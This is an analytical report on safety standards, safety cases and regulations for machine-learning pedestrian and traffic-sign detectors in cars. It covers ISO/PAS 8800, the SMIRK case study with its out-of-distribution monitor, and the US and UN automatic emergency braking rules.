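ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. The 172-page document costs 227 Swiss francs, but its introduction, scope and contents list are free.

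According to the introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are "not possible", because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Developers instead have to build an argument that their particular system is safe. The document applies whether AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers both the detector and a learned runtime monitor.

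Much of what is publicly known about the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 comes from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked case that restates many of them. Richard Hawkins of the University of York wrote it for the British Standards Institution (BSI). In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, while an "informative" annex contains only guidance. All eight annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 are informative. The table separates requirements from guidance for the topics related to self-assessment.

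| Topic | Requirement ("shall") | Guidance, or no public detail |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Define it in enough detail to begin the AI safety work | How much detail is enough |
| AI safety requirements | Trace each one to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure | Whether any of them must concern confidence |
| Known insufficiencies | Report requirements that the AI system doesn't fully meet, or meets in only part of the input space | What the rest of the vehicle should do about them |
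| Metrics and thresholds | Give every test case pass/fail criteria | Typical metrics, threshold design |
| Architecture | Define sufficient measures and argue that they work | Calibration, OOD data, monitoring of several scores |
| Operation | Specify what the AI system needs for safety measures during driving | Monitoring of changing surroundings, field data, retraining |

Judging by the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft, its section on confidence calibration and uncertainty is about a page long at most. Neither the free parts of the draft nor the requirements that Hawkins restates set a numerical limit for calibration error or for the share of out-of-distribution inputs that a monitor must catch. Given the introduction, the paid text probably doesn't set one either.

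Hawkins divides the input space into a semantic part, which describes the world the vehicle drives in, and a syntactic part, which describes the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. An image of a crouching person in low sun can fit both descriptions and still be unlike anything in the training data. Checking that an input lies within the defined space therefore cannot replace out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

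The duty to report insufficiencies matters most for the crouching person. If tests show that the detector finds standing people in glare but not crouching ones, its developers must report this to the "encompassing system", the larger vehicle system around the detector. The engineers responsible for that system might then add radar, lower the maximum speed or turn the function off in low sun. If testing misses the weakness, they won't know that such changes are needed.

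The headings include threshold design, and the testing requirements would apply to whatever threshold the developer chooses. But Taylor and colleagues point out, in discussing two earlier studies, that thresholds tuned once on familiar validation data don't guarantee a miss rate when conditions change. A developer could fully document a threshold of 0.448 and still not know how many correct detections of pedestrians it discards in glare.

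A chapter on operation covers the work after the car goes on sale. Only its headings are public, and they include technical safety measures, data from the field, retraining and periodic review of the safety argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists insufficiencies found in operation among the recommended sources of new AI safety requirements. A crash with a crouching person should therefore lead to a new requirement, at least for the company that learns of it.

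*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its own runtime monitor, FAME, as a way to meet parts of both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. FAME's records link each safety goal to a formal rule and to the monitor's verdicts during driving. These records would help an auditor but don't show that the monitor catches the right failures. Engineers can easily write a formal rule that a tracked person must not vanish for more than half a second, but they have no comparable rule for deciding that a strange shape is a person.

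### Stop signs within 80 metres

Hawkins's case concerns a YOLO detector that recognises traffic signs for an automated vehicle. A vehicle-level analysis sets how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of stop signs expected over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The engineers then use the camera's frame rate, the vehicle's speed and its braking distance to turn this probability into a requirement for single frames. The detector must find a stop sign in the correct location in 95 percent of the frames that contain one within 80 metres.

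At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car takes about 57 frames to cover 80 metres, so the requirement allows it to miss the sign in about three of them. As with pedestrians, scattered misses do little harm. But the requirement doesn't separately limit persistent misses, so a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth also meets it.

The limit on false detections is ambiguously worded. Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this could permit false detections in up to 99 percent of frames, which can't be the intention. Hawkins probably means that at least 99 percent of frames without a stop sign must be free of false detections. At ten frames a second, that still allows six false detections a minute. The sentence could also mean that the detector must never give a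 nonexistent sign a confidence above 0.99. That would be the case's only requirement about confidence, and it would permit a false sign with a score of 0.98.

A third requirement limits the error in a sign's position to 1.2 metres. Hawkins combines all three into one test of the detector, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. For a single class such as stop signs, this is the area under a curve,

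$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

where $r$ is recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, and $p(r)$ is the share of its detections that are correct at that recall. A detector that finds 90 percent of signs without a single false alarm, and never finds the others, scores exactly 0.90. It passes this test but can't meet the 95 percent requirement if all the signs were within 80 metres. Hawkins does say that developers must justify that their mAP limit satisfies the original requirements, and this example shows why.

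Average precision also does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A detector whose scores are badly wrong could therefore pass every numerical test in the case, unless the limit on false detections is actually about confidence.

The detector has to reach 0.90 in a range of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Covering every combination once for each of the 43 sign types in the original data would take 74,304 images, but the set contains about 52,000. Some combinations can't occur, and the developers add synthetic rain, fog and glare to fill gaps. Synthetic glare can show how the detector handles real sunlight only if the two look enough alike.

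People who didn't develop the detector assemble the images for the final tests, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. In the case, the chosen detector keeps its mAP above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If that isn't enough, its developers can ask the vehicle's engineers to permit driving only up to a certain fog density.

The clearest form of self-assessment in the case happens before detection. A preprocessing step might reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage or dead pixels, and the vehicle could then enter a safe state. This is one possible design, not a requirement of ISO/PAS 8800.

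### From stop signs to pedestrians

UK regulations define which signs can appear on the road, and Hawkins's data requirements call for an equal number of examples of each. No such list exists for people. If a developer dropped sign damage from the list of conditions and added four postures, five kinds of clothing and three kinds of mobility aid, there would be 34,560 combinations, and a person in a carnival costume might still fit none of them.

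Stop signs also stay in place, so a vehicle could use its GPS position to estimate how likely one is, as Hawkins mentions, but a map can't show where someone is crouching. People can appear from behind a van at 10 metres, so the requirement would have to define when a person is visible enough to count. It would also need to limit errors in speed and direction. The 1.2 metre position error allowed for a sign would be too large at the kerb, where it could affect whether a person seems to be in the road.

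For pedestrians, a limit on misses per encounter would be more useful than a limit per frame. If a company accepts one missed person in the car's path per 10 million kilometres and expects to encounter someone there every 10,000 kilometres, the detector could miss one such person in 1,000. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 independent encounters without a miss. Few of those encounters would involve people crouching in low sun, so that group would need its own tests and limit. Otherwise a good average could hide a very high miss rate for them, as the average for research detectors hid their higher miss rate for children.

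Image rejection would help with only half of the low-sun case. It might catch an image washed out by the sun, but not a sharp image of a crouching person, because the brightness and noise of that image are normal. The safe state is also harder to define for emergency braking. If the car switches the function off and alerts the driver, it relies on a person who is also looking into the sun.

### Standards for vehicles without a supervising driver

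ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, which begin at Level 3 under SAE's definitions. It was still in preparation when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, whose introduction says that Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, says the annex covers the safety and cybersecurity of AI. The annex may well include advice on confidence or unfamiliar inputs, but these public descriptions contain no limit for either.

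UL 4600, a standard from the US standards body UL Standards & Engagement, assumes that no human is supervising the vehicle or expected to intervene, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). Pedestrian AEB and Level 2 systems are therefore outside its scope. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard covers the reliability of the hardware and software needed for machine learning and for sensing the surroundings. The freely available summaries don't mention confidence scores.

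UL 4600 requires a safety case, which *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. A driver assistance manufacturer could use the same approach but would also need evidence about how drivers behave.

### Revisions in 2026

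All three ISO documents are under revision, and ISO 26262 is furthest along. A draft third edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, on software, is out for comment, and the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, has a stage date of 14 October 2026. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and ISO has not changed its description of the standard's scope.

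ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a series of full International Standards. ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part of the existing specification in March 2026 and registered two new projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements that don't depend on the type of AI or its use. Later parts are to contain more detailed requirements for machine learning.

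Work on a separate technical report applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples began on 2 June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project listing by the German standards institute DIN. The report could eventually include a worked example closer to pedestrian detection than Hawkins's, but ISO hasn't announced which examples it will contain.

### Leaving the limit to the developer

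The main criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 is that it leaves out the hardest step, turning the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that the document assumes this has already been done. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the step to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but according to the paper, neither provides it for Level 3 systems.

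Driver assistance has a similar problem, because the acceptable error rate, like the braking threshold, depends on how often the driver steps in. Suppose a company accepts one collision for every 1,000 people in the car's path. Its detector can miss 1 percent of them if drivers prevent nine out of ten of the collisions that would result, but only 0.2 percent if they prevent half. The company makes this assumption itself, and it benefits from assuming that drivers step in more often because its detector can then miss more people.

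ISO gives the variety of systems as its reason for not setting detailed requirements, and this is partly convincing. A miss rate that is tolerable in a car with a second, independent sensor may be far too high in a car with only a camera. Developers could also easily meet a universal limit on calibration error without improving the system, since counting more boxes that are almost certainly background lowers the ECE. A limit on missed OOD inputs would have a similar weakness, because a monitor that flags giraffes as unfamiliar may miss people in unusual clothing.

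These are good reasons not to set a single number for all cars, but they don't justify keeping each company's numbers private. A standard could require developers to publish how many people their system misses at the threshold it uses, with separate figures for crouching people, wheelchair users, darkness and glare. Companies would still choose their own limits, but regulators and buyers could compare them.

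## What does a safety case for a pedestrian detector look like?

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, so the best one to study is SMIRK's, which Borg and colleagues released with the code, the images and the test reports. They believe it is the first completely open safety case for a learned component in a driver assistance system. It covers the detector and its runtime monitor within SMIRK's narrow operational design domain (ODD).

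### Six stages and 34 artefacts

Standards such as ISO 21448 leave developers to decide how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Borg and colleagues did this with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method co-written by Richard Hawkins, who also wrote the stop-sign case. AMLAS has six stages and 34 artefacts, which can be documents, sets of images or the trained network itself.

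| Stage | What the developer has to establish | Examples from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Hazard analysis, description of the road and weather |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements that follow from these | Limits on misses and false detections |
| 3. Data | Suitable images, in three separate sets | 185 GB of simulated images and labels |
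| 4. Learning | A suitable network that passes its developers' own tests | Log of training decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests on images that had no influence on training | Tests by engineers who didn't develop the network |
| 6. Deployment | Safe behaviour once the component is part of the vehicle | 38 simulated driving scenarios, log of known errors |

Each stage ends with an argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, with a claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In stage 5, for example, the top claim is that the network meets its safety requirements. The narrower claims are that the testers were independent and that the network passed their tests, and the test results are the evidence for the second claim. An assessor can use the diagram to find claims without evidence, but still has to judge whether the evidence is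 good enough.

### From a hazard to a set of images

The project partners identified two hazards in a workshop: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. Both led to the system requirement that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To avoid misses, the detector must identify every pedestrian with whom the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds. To avoid needless braking, SMIRK must reject input that doesn't resemble the training data.

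No detector finds every pedestrian, so the next level of requirements sets numerical limits, including the 7 percent miss rate for single frames and the rule for five-frame sequences. Borg and colleagues adapted these limits from earlier research and checked that they were feasible. They didn't derive them from a tolerable number of collisions, which is how Hawkins set the limit for missed stop signs, so the case doesn't show why 7 percent is safe enough.

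The data requirements specify all types of pedestrian in the ODD, at distances from 10 to 100 metres. The simulator has eight human figures, and Borg and colleagues ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and starting points.

They also used different figures for training, developer testing and independent testing. The network learned from a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in business clothes. Its developers tested it on a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual clothes. The independent testers used a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Every figure in the tests was therefore new to the network, which makes the tests harder than if all three sets had shared the same figures.

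### How the monitor decides

When the detector reports a pedestrian, SMIRK crops the image to the bounding box and stretches the crop to a fixed shape. Its autoencoder then compresses the crop to 1,024 numbers, about 3 percent of the original size, and rebuilds it. The monitor rejects the detection if the average squared error is above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 6 percent of the range.

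Borg and colleagues set this threshold so that the monitor would reject roughly as many validation images as there were outliers among them. The only outliers were cylinders, which made up 0.23 percent of the development data, or about 64 of the 27,843 validation images. The threshold therefore depends on how common cylinders were in the data, and they used no images of unfamiliar people to set it.

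An earlier version of the monitor examined the whole frame. It responded to large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cylinder changed too little of the picture to stand out. The version that examines only the box can't reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images, and they switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 metres away.

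If an object looks anomalous in one frame, SMIRK rejects it and ignores it from then on, even if it looks ordinary in every later frame. The car doesn't brake, and the driver stays in control. The safety case classes this as an acceptable response, which is true for a traffic cone but not for a person in unusual clothing.

### Test results with and without the monitor

The independent testers used 208,884 images. The table compares the results with the requirements as Borg and colleagues first wrote them.

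| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces too many false detections, and too many sequences contain repeated misses when the monitor is added. Borg and colleagues still conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, because their test compares the sequence result with a limit of 3 percent instead of 1 percent. The detector's excess of false detections is less serious than it looks, because about half of them were children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right. Without these cases, the false detection rate would be close to the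 limit of 0.1 percent.

The monitor also adds misses, which is a bigger concern. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, or about nine for each false detection removed. In the developers' own tests, it had removed 431 false detections and added only 20 misses.

The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. All three pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about 29,000 of the images taken at that range, which means the monitor rejected him in almost 9 percent of them. If the 7 percent limit applied to each type of person separately, SMIRK would fail it for construction workers. Borg and colleagues did check children separately, because they were the group with the most errors, but found that SMIRK missed only 0.81 percent of them within 50 metres.

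The most likely explanation is that his work clothes looked too different from the office and casual clothes in the training images. Any monitor that deletes unfamiliar detections can delete an ordinary road user whom the detector has recognised, as happened here.

The driving tests didn't reveal the problem. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres from the car. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked for the shapes.

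Only four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, and the testers repeated each with slightly different values. A system that ignored him in 9 percent of encounters would still have a 47 percent chance of passing eight independent runs.

### Cones, spheres and real roads

Borg and colleagues warn that a simulator limits the validity of negative examples (images of things that aren't pedestrians). The simulated world contains only what someone adds to it, and its scenery barely changes apart from moving clouds. The detector learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the developers added cylinders to its training images. Its tests then used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Rejecting these shapes is poor evidence that the system would reject a statue or a poster of a person.

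The low rate of false detections is also specific to the test images, only 3 percent of which contained no pedestrian. On a real road, most objects that the radar detects would not be pedestrians, so false detections would have many more chances to occur. The monitor's ability to remove them would then be more valuable, but it would also have to handle far more kinds of clothing than it did in the simulator.

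The radar was simplified too, with every pedestrian given the same radar signature and every shape given that of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests. They haven't systematically analysed how the safety case would apply to a real vehicle, but they expect the requirements to carry over and the work on data and deployment to change most.

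Borg and colleagues also report a lesson about choosing between versions of a network saved during training. By default, YOLOv5's selection formula gives 90 percent of the weight to a measure that rewards tightly fitting boxes. They replaced the formula with average precision at an overlap (IoU) of 0.5, partly because an assessor can understand the new measure more easily. This seems sensible because a braking system has little need for very tight boxes, but neither formula gives extra weight to finding children or construction workers.

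Legal concerns made the case difficult to publish. The companies involved were very reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability, so the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. This makes it harder for outsiders to check how independent the testers were. Similar fears may explain why so few safety cases are public.

### Pedestrians at a British crossing

Many of SMIRK's requirements come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). Its example is an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing in the UK by day, in variable weather. When the car is 50 metres away, its detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It must locate each person to within 50 centimetres and miss them in no more than one of five frames.

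Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres as the distance for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h if the car slows by 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car stops in 3 seconds and needs only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the system 1.5 seconds to recognise the person, although they don't present this distance as a margin.

Their camera delivers 30 frames a second, so five frames last a sixth of a second. The next component in the car filters out changes that last a single frame. Borg and colleagues adopted the five-frame rule for SMIRK, whose camera delivers 10 frames a second. The rule is less strict there because each permitted miss lasts three times as long.

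Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public dataset of real images, against their data requirements. The camera's format and position were suitable, but the footage came only from North America and Eastern Europe. The videos showed no people with disabilities, nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, nobody running and no fog. Most pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on JAAD had a log-average miss rate of 29 percent for people more than 50 pixels tall, and 47 percent for those between 50 and 75 pixels.

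The comparison shows that by writing requirements down, a developer can find such gaps before training a network. But Gauerhof and colleagues require only a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, which leaves open how many kinds are enough. Borg and colleagues replaced this with a requirement for all types, which was possible only because their simulator contains eight figures.

### How much trust the evidence deserves

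Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, propose that a safety case should also argue why its evidence deserves trust. They call this a confidence argument, and "confidence" here has nothing to do with a detector's score. They identify six points that need one:

- the assumptions about where the system operates
- the performance required of the network
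- the training process
- the training data
- the test data
- the conclusions drawn from the test results

For the conclusions, they express the problem as an implication. A test result $E(s)$ on a sample of images $s$ supports the safety case only if

$$E(s) > \text{target} \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(G(i, M(i))\big) > \text{required performance}$$

for every input $i$ that fits the stated assumptions. $M(i)$ is the network's output, and $G$ means that this output meets the safety guarantee. SMIRK's tests show that the left side is true for three simulated people. A developer who wants to use the detector on a real road would have to show that the right side then follows for everyone who might appear there.

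Burton and colleagues also demonstrate a weakness that a simple count of missed pedestrians wouldn't reveal. They trained a network on street scenes and looked for internal signals that responded to the lower half of a person's body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. Ten signals that had been active for 80 to 85 percent of the people were now active for only 5 to 25 percent, so part of the network evidently depends on seeing legs. In one example, though, the network still detected a woman whose lower half was covered.

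SMIRK's tests could hardly detect such a dependence, because the simulated road has no prams or parked cars to hide anyone's legs. Its "occluded" pedestrians are people cut off by the edge of the image. Even without the monitor, the detector missed them in 165 of 1,031 images, or 16 percent. Its misses within 50 metres also total 165, so probably all of them were people cut off by the edge. The overall miss rate is low, but the rate for people just entering the camera's view is much higher.

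In his University of Oldenburg dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) argues that nobody can yet formulate a safety argument for using neural-network pedestrian detectors in automated driving, because the methods and metrics for verifiable evidence are missing. In his example, a modern detector finds a pedestrian directly in front of the car but misses the same pedestrian after he adds random black and white pixels to the image. Engineers can't identify the cause of such an error if they don't know what the network responds to.

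Feifel's solution is a detector that recognises body parts and compares them with stored descriptions of each part. An engineer can then see which parts led to a detection, instead of searching for a dependence on legs after training. He trained it on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to real scenes. This training method is more promising for use on real roads than training on simulated images alone. The detector's use of body parts would also help engineers understand errors, but it may still miss a person if a bulky costume hides those parts.

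### Inputs nobody has thought of

Burton and colleagues also want evidence that a test's conclusions hold when the cause of a failure is unknown. Providing this evidence is the hardest part of a safety case for a pedestrian detector. SMIRK avoids most of the problem by restricting its ODD to eight people and five shapes. An ODD for real roads can't exclude people in unfamiliar clothes, even if it excludes night or snow.

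Alternatively, developers can look for general weaknesses in networks instead of trying to imagine every unusual person. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists such weaknesses, including unreliable confidence information, with possible remedies. A later revision, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), has fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the network, and how developers evaluate it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) proposes building a safety case by showing systematically that such concerns are absent, and illustrates the method with a driverless regional train.

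This makes the task more manageable, because overconfidence about a person in a costume and overconfidence about a person in a wheelchair count as the same concern. But a developer can show that a detector isn't overconfident only by testing it on images, and those images may not include the people it is overconfident about. Borg and colleagues note that Willers and colleagues themselves consider it an open question how to decide whether a safety case covers a concern well enough.

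Developers can also simulate unforeseen kinds of people by leaving some known kinds out of the training data and testing whether the detector finds them. SMIRK's separate sets do this with five figures, and within 80 metres the detector alone found all five reliably. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector that failed on a quarter of all new kinds of people would still have a 24 percent chance of passing a test with five. The same approach exposed the monitor's problem with the construction worker, so it would be worth repeating with many more figures.

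A developer can estimate how often pedestrians of kinds missing from the data will appear, without knowing what they look like. Suppose annotators sort $N$ randomly chosen pedestrians into kinds, and $n_1$ of those kinds occur exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the probability that the next pedestrian belongs to an unseen kind is about $n_1/N$. With 10,000 pedestrians and 20 kinds that occur once, this probability is 0.2 percent. If the detector misses half of the pedestrians of unseen kinds, they alone cause one miss per 1,000 pedestrians. If the company accepts no more than one miss per 1,000, the detector would then have to detect every pedestrian of the kinds already seen.

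The estimate depends on how finely the annotators divide people into kinds, and on whether the data come from the places where the car will drive. It also doesn't measure how often the detector misses people of unseen kinds. The developer has to assume a figure for that, and the safest assumption is that the detector misses them all.

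## What do vehicle regulations and consumer tests require?

A carmaker can't legally sell a car that breaks the vehicle regulations, whereas standards and safety cases are mostly voluntary. The regulations specify a dummy, a speed and a light level, and the car passes if it brakes well enough. They set few requirements for how the detector works. Consumer tests take the same approach but award ratings instead of permission to sell.

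In the US, carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them later. Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, including EU members, use type approval, in which an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

### Twelve US tests with two mannequins

NHTSA adopted its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires pedestrian AEB to work between 10 and 73 km/h, in daylight and in the dark. To pass a test, the car must warn the driver with a sound and a red symbol, and brake automatically without hitting the mannequin.

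| Scenario | Mannequin | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right at 5 km/h, near the car's right side | Adult | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Crosses from the right at 5 km/h, to the middle of the car | Adult | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Crosses from the left at 8 km/h | Adult | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Steps out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h | Child | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
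| Stands in the lane, facing away | Adult | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Walks along the lane, away from the car, at 5 km/h | Adult | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and dark |

Testers run the dark scenarios with both low beams and high beams, which makes twelve combinations of scenario and lighting. The rule doesn't set a number of runs for each combination. A car that hits the mannequin in 10 percent of runs would have a 28 percent chance of passing all twelve if testers ran each one once.

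The child scenario leaves the least time for recognition. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres to the right of the path of the test car's centre. At 5 km/h, the child needs about 1.6 seconds to cover that distance, and a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in the same time. If the car needs 12 metres to stop, it has about 10 metres, or 0.7 seconds, to detect the child and start braking, which is seven frames at ten frames a second.

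The other test conditions are much easier than real traffic. The road is dry, and no rain, fog, smoke or airborne dust may affect visibility. Testers may not drive towards or away from a low sun. Apart from the objects a test requires, nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, so shop displays and statues cannot confuse the detector.

Daylight means at least 2,000 lux and darkness at most 0.2 lux. The rule doesn't require tests at light levels in between, such as the 20 lux recommended for crossings. A car that stops in both daylight and darkness will probably also stop on a lit street, but more light didn't always improve braking in the few IIHS trials.

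### A steel plate and a gap between two cars

FMVSS 127 also has two tests for needless braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives between two cars parked 4.5 metres apart. The system must not add 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to any braking by the driver.

Neither test includes a person-like object that the car should not brake for, so a car that brakes hard for every poster of a pedestrian could pass both. The tests also can't measure how often a system brakes needlessly in ordinary driving, which is what the complaints about Tesla described.

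### When the warning light has to come on

FMVSS 127 requires the system to continuously detect malfunctions, including "performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions", and to turn on a warning light (a telltale) when it finds one. The light must also come on if the system adjusts its own performance so far that it would no longer meet the rule's requirements.

Mud on the camera is clearly an obstruction, but low sun is harder to classify because nothing covers the lens. If a system detects the glare and reduces its braking, it has to turn on the warning light. A system that doesn't detect the glare makes no adjustment, so it has to warn the driver only if glare counts as an obstruction or a malfunction. In investigation EA26002, NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD similarly fails to detect poor visibility.

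The duty to warn the driver doesn't cover unfamiliar pedestrians either. A detector can give a crouching person a confidence score of 0.2 without any malfunction or sensor obstruction, so the warning light stays off.

The rule as adopted has no test for the warning light. Testers clean the sensors beforehand and run tests only when the light is off, meaning the car has detected no fault.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

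On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for FMVSS 127 from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers, and companies that finish or alter vehicles built by others, would have until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule that changes it, although the agency titled its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register.

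The proposal would also add procedures to verify that a system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. This could close the gap in the current tests, but how well depends on which malfunctions the testers create. A thin film of dust that hides only distant pedestrians would be a much more useful test than tape over the lens, which changes the whole image and should be easy to detect.

NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models for its rating programme indicate that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA gave no figures in the announcement, so it's unclear how many models failed, or how often they hit a pedestrian mannequin rather than a car. The agency also fears that carmakers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles, according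 to the notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*.

Carmakers have opposed the rule from the start. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider it in June 2024. NHTSA corrected an error in the test with the hidden child and clarified the rules for warnings, but rejected most other requests. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold in February.

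The Alliance considers the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. It argues that without substantial changes, cars with AEB would drive erratically and confuse their drivers. Its main technical objection concerns stopping for vehicles ahead at up to 100 km/h rather than for pedestrians.

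Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since carmakers already had more than five years and 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The group, an alliance of insurers and safety, consumer and medical organisations, also opposes any weakening of the requirements. It finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to introduce self-driving cars sooner, since they also depend on automatic braking.

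The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that carmakers could meet the rule in time, because two of the three cars in the IIHS night tests had pedestrian AEB and still usually hit the dummy. The Subaru Forester, which nearly always stopped, is better evidence. But IIHS tested at 40 km/h, and a car at 60 km/h needs more than twice the distance to stop, so its detector has to recognise the person from much further away.

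NHTSA has estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. By that estimate, a two-year delay would result in about 720 more deaths if no carmaker improved its systems before the new deadline, and fewer if some did. These figures include deaths and injuries from crashes between cars.

The disagreement is partly about phantom detections. A carmaker could pass more of the tests in the dark by lowering the decision threshold, but its cars would then brake needlessly more often, and the tests with the steel plate and the parked cars would reveal little of this. NHTSA is asking for data on needless braking and its dangers. If the data show a serious risk, better tests for needless braking would address it more directly than giving carmakers two more years.

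### Regulation 152: failures and weather

UN Regulation 152 covers AEB in passenger cars and light vans. Each country decides whether to make AEB compulsory, and the EU has done so. In the pedestrian test, a child-sized dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h in daylight while the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h. The regulation has no test in the dark, so the US rule is much stricter on this point. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, a history of the regulation's amendments, lists tougher requirements for the pedestrian scenario, due to take effect in stages from May 2024.

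The Australian Government's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) would make AEB for pedestrians and cyclists compulsory on new models from November 2027. It reproduces a recent version of Regulation 152 and defines a self-check as a function that looks continuously for a system failure, at least while the system is active. The system must warn the driver when it finds a failure, and a blinded or misaligned sensor counts as one if the system detects it. As in the US rule, a detector that works as built but doesn't recognise someone does not count as a failure.

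The drafters acknowledge in the introduction that no system can achieve the required performance in all conditions, partly because of weather, road grip and poor infrastructure. They also want false warnings and false braking to stay rare enough not to "encourage the driver to switch the system off". This criterion limits phantom detections only weakly, because a driver may leave the system on despite occasional hard braking that endangers the car behind. An annex describes scenarios for checking false reactions.

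A carmaker could also tune a system for the test and let it do little in other conditions. GlobalAutoRegs records a European Commission proposal, since superseded, that would have let testers check that the system wasn't switched off, or its control strategy unreasonably changed, outside the specified conditions. This check would detect a car that disables AEB at dusk, but not one that leaves AEB on and fails to recognise people.

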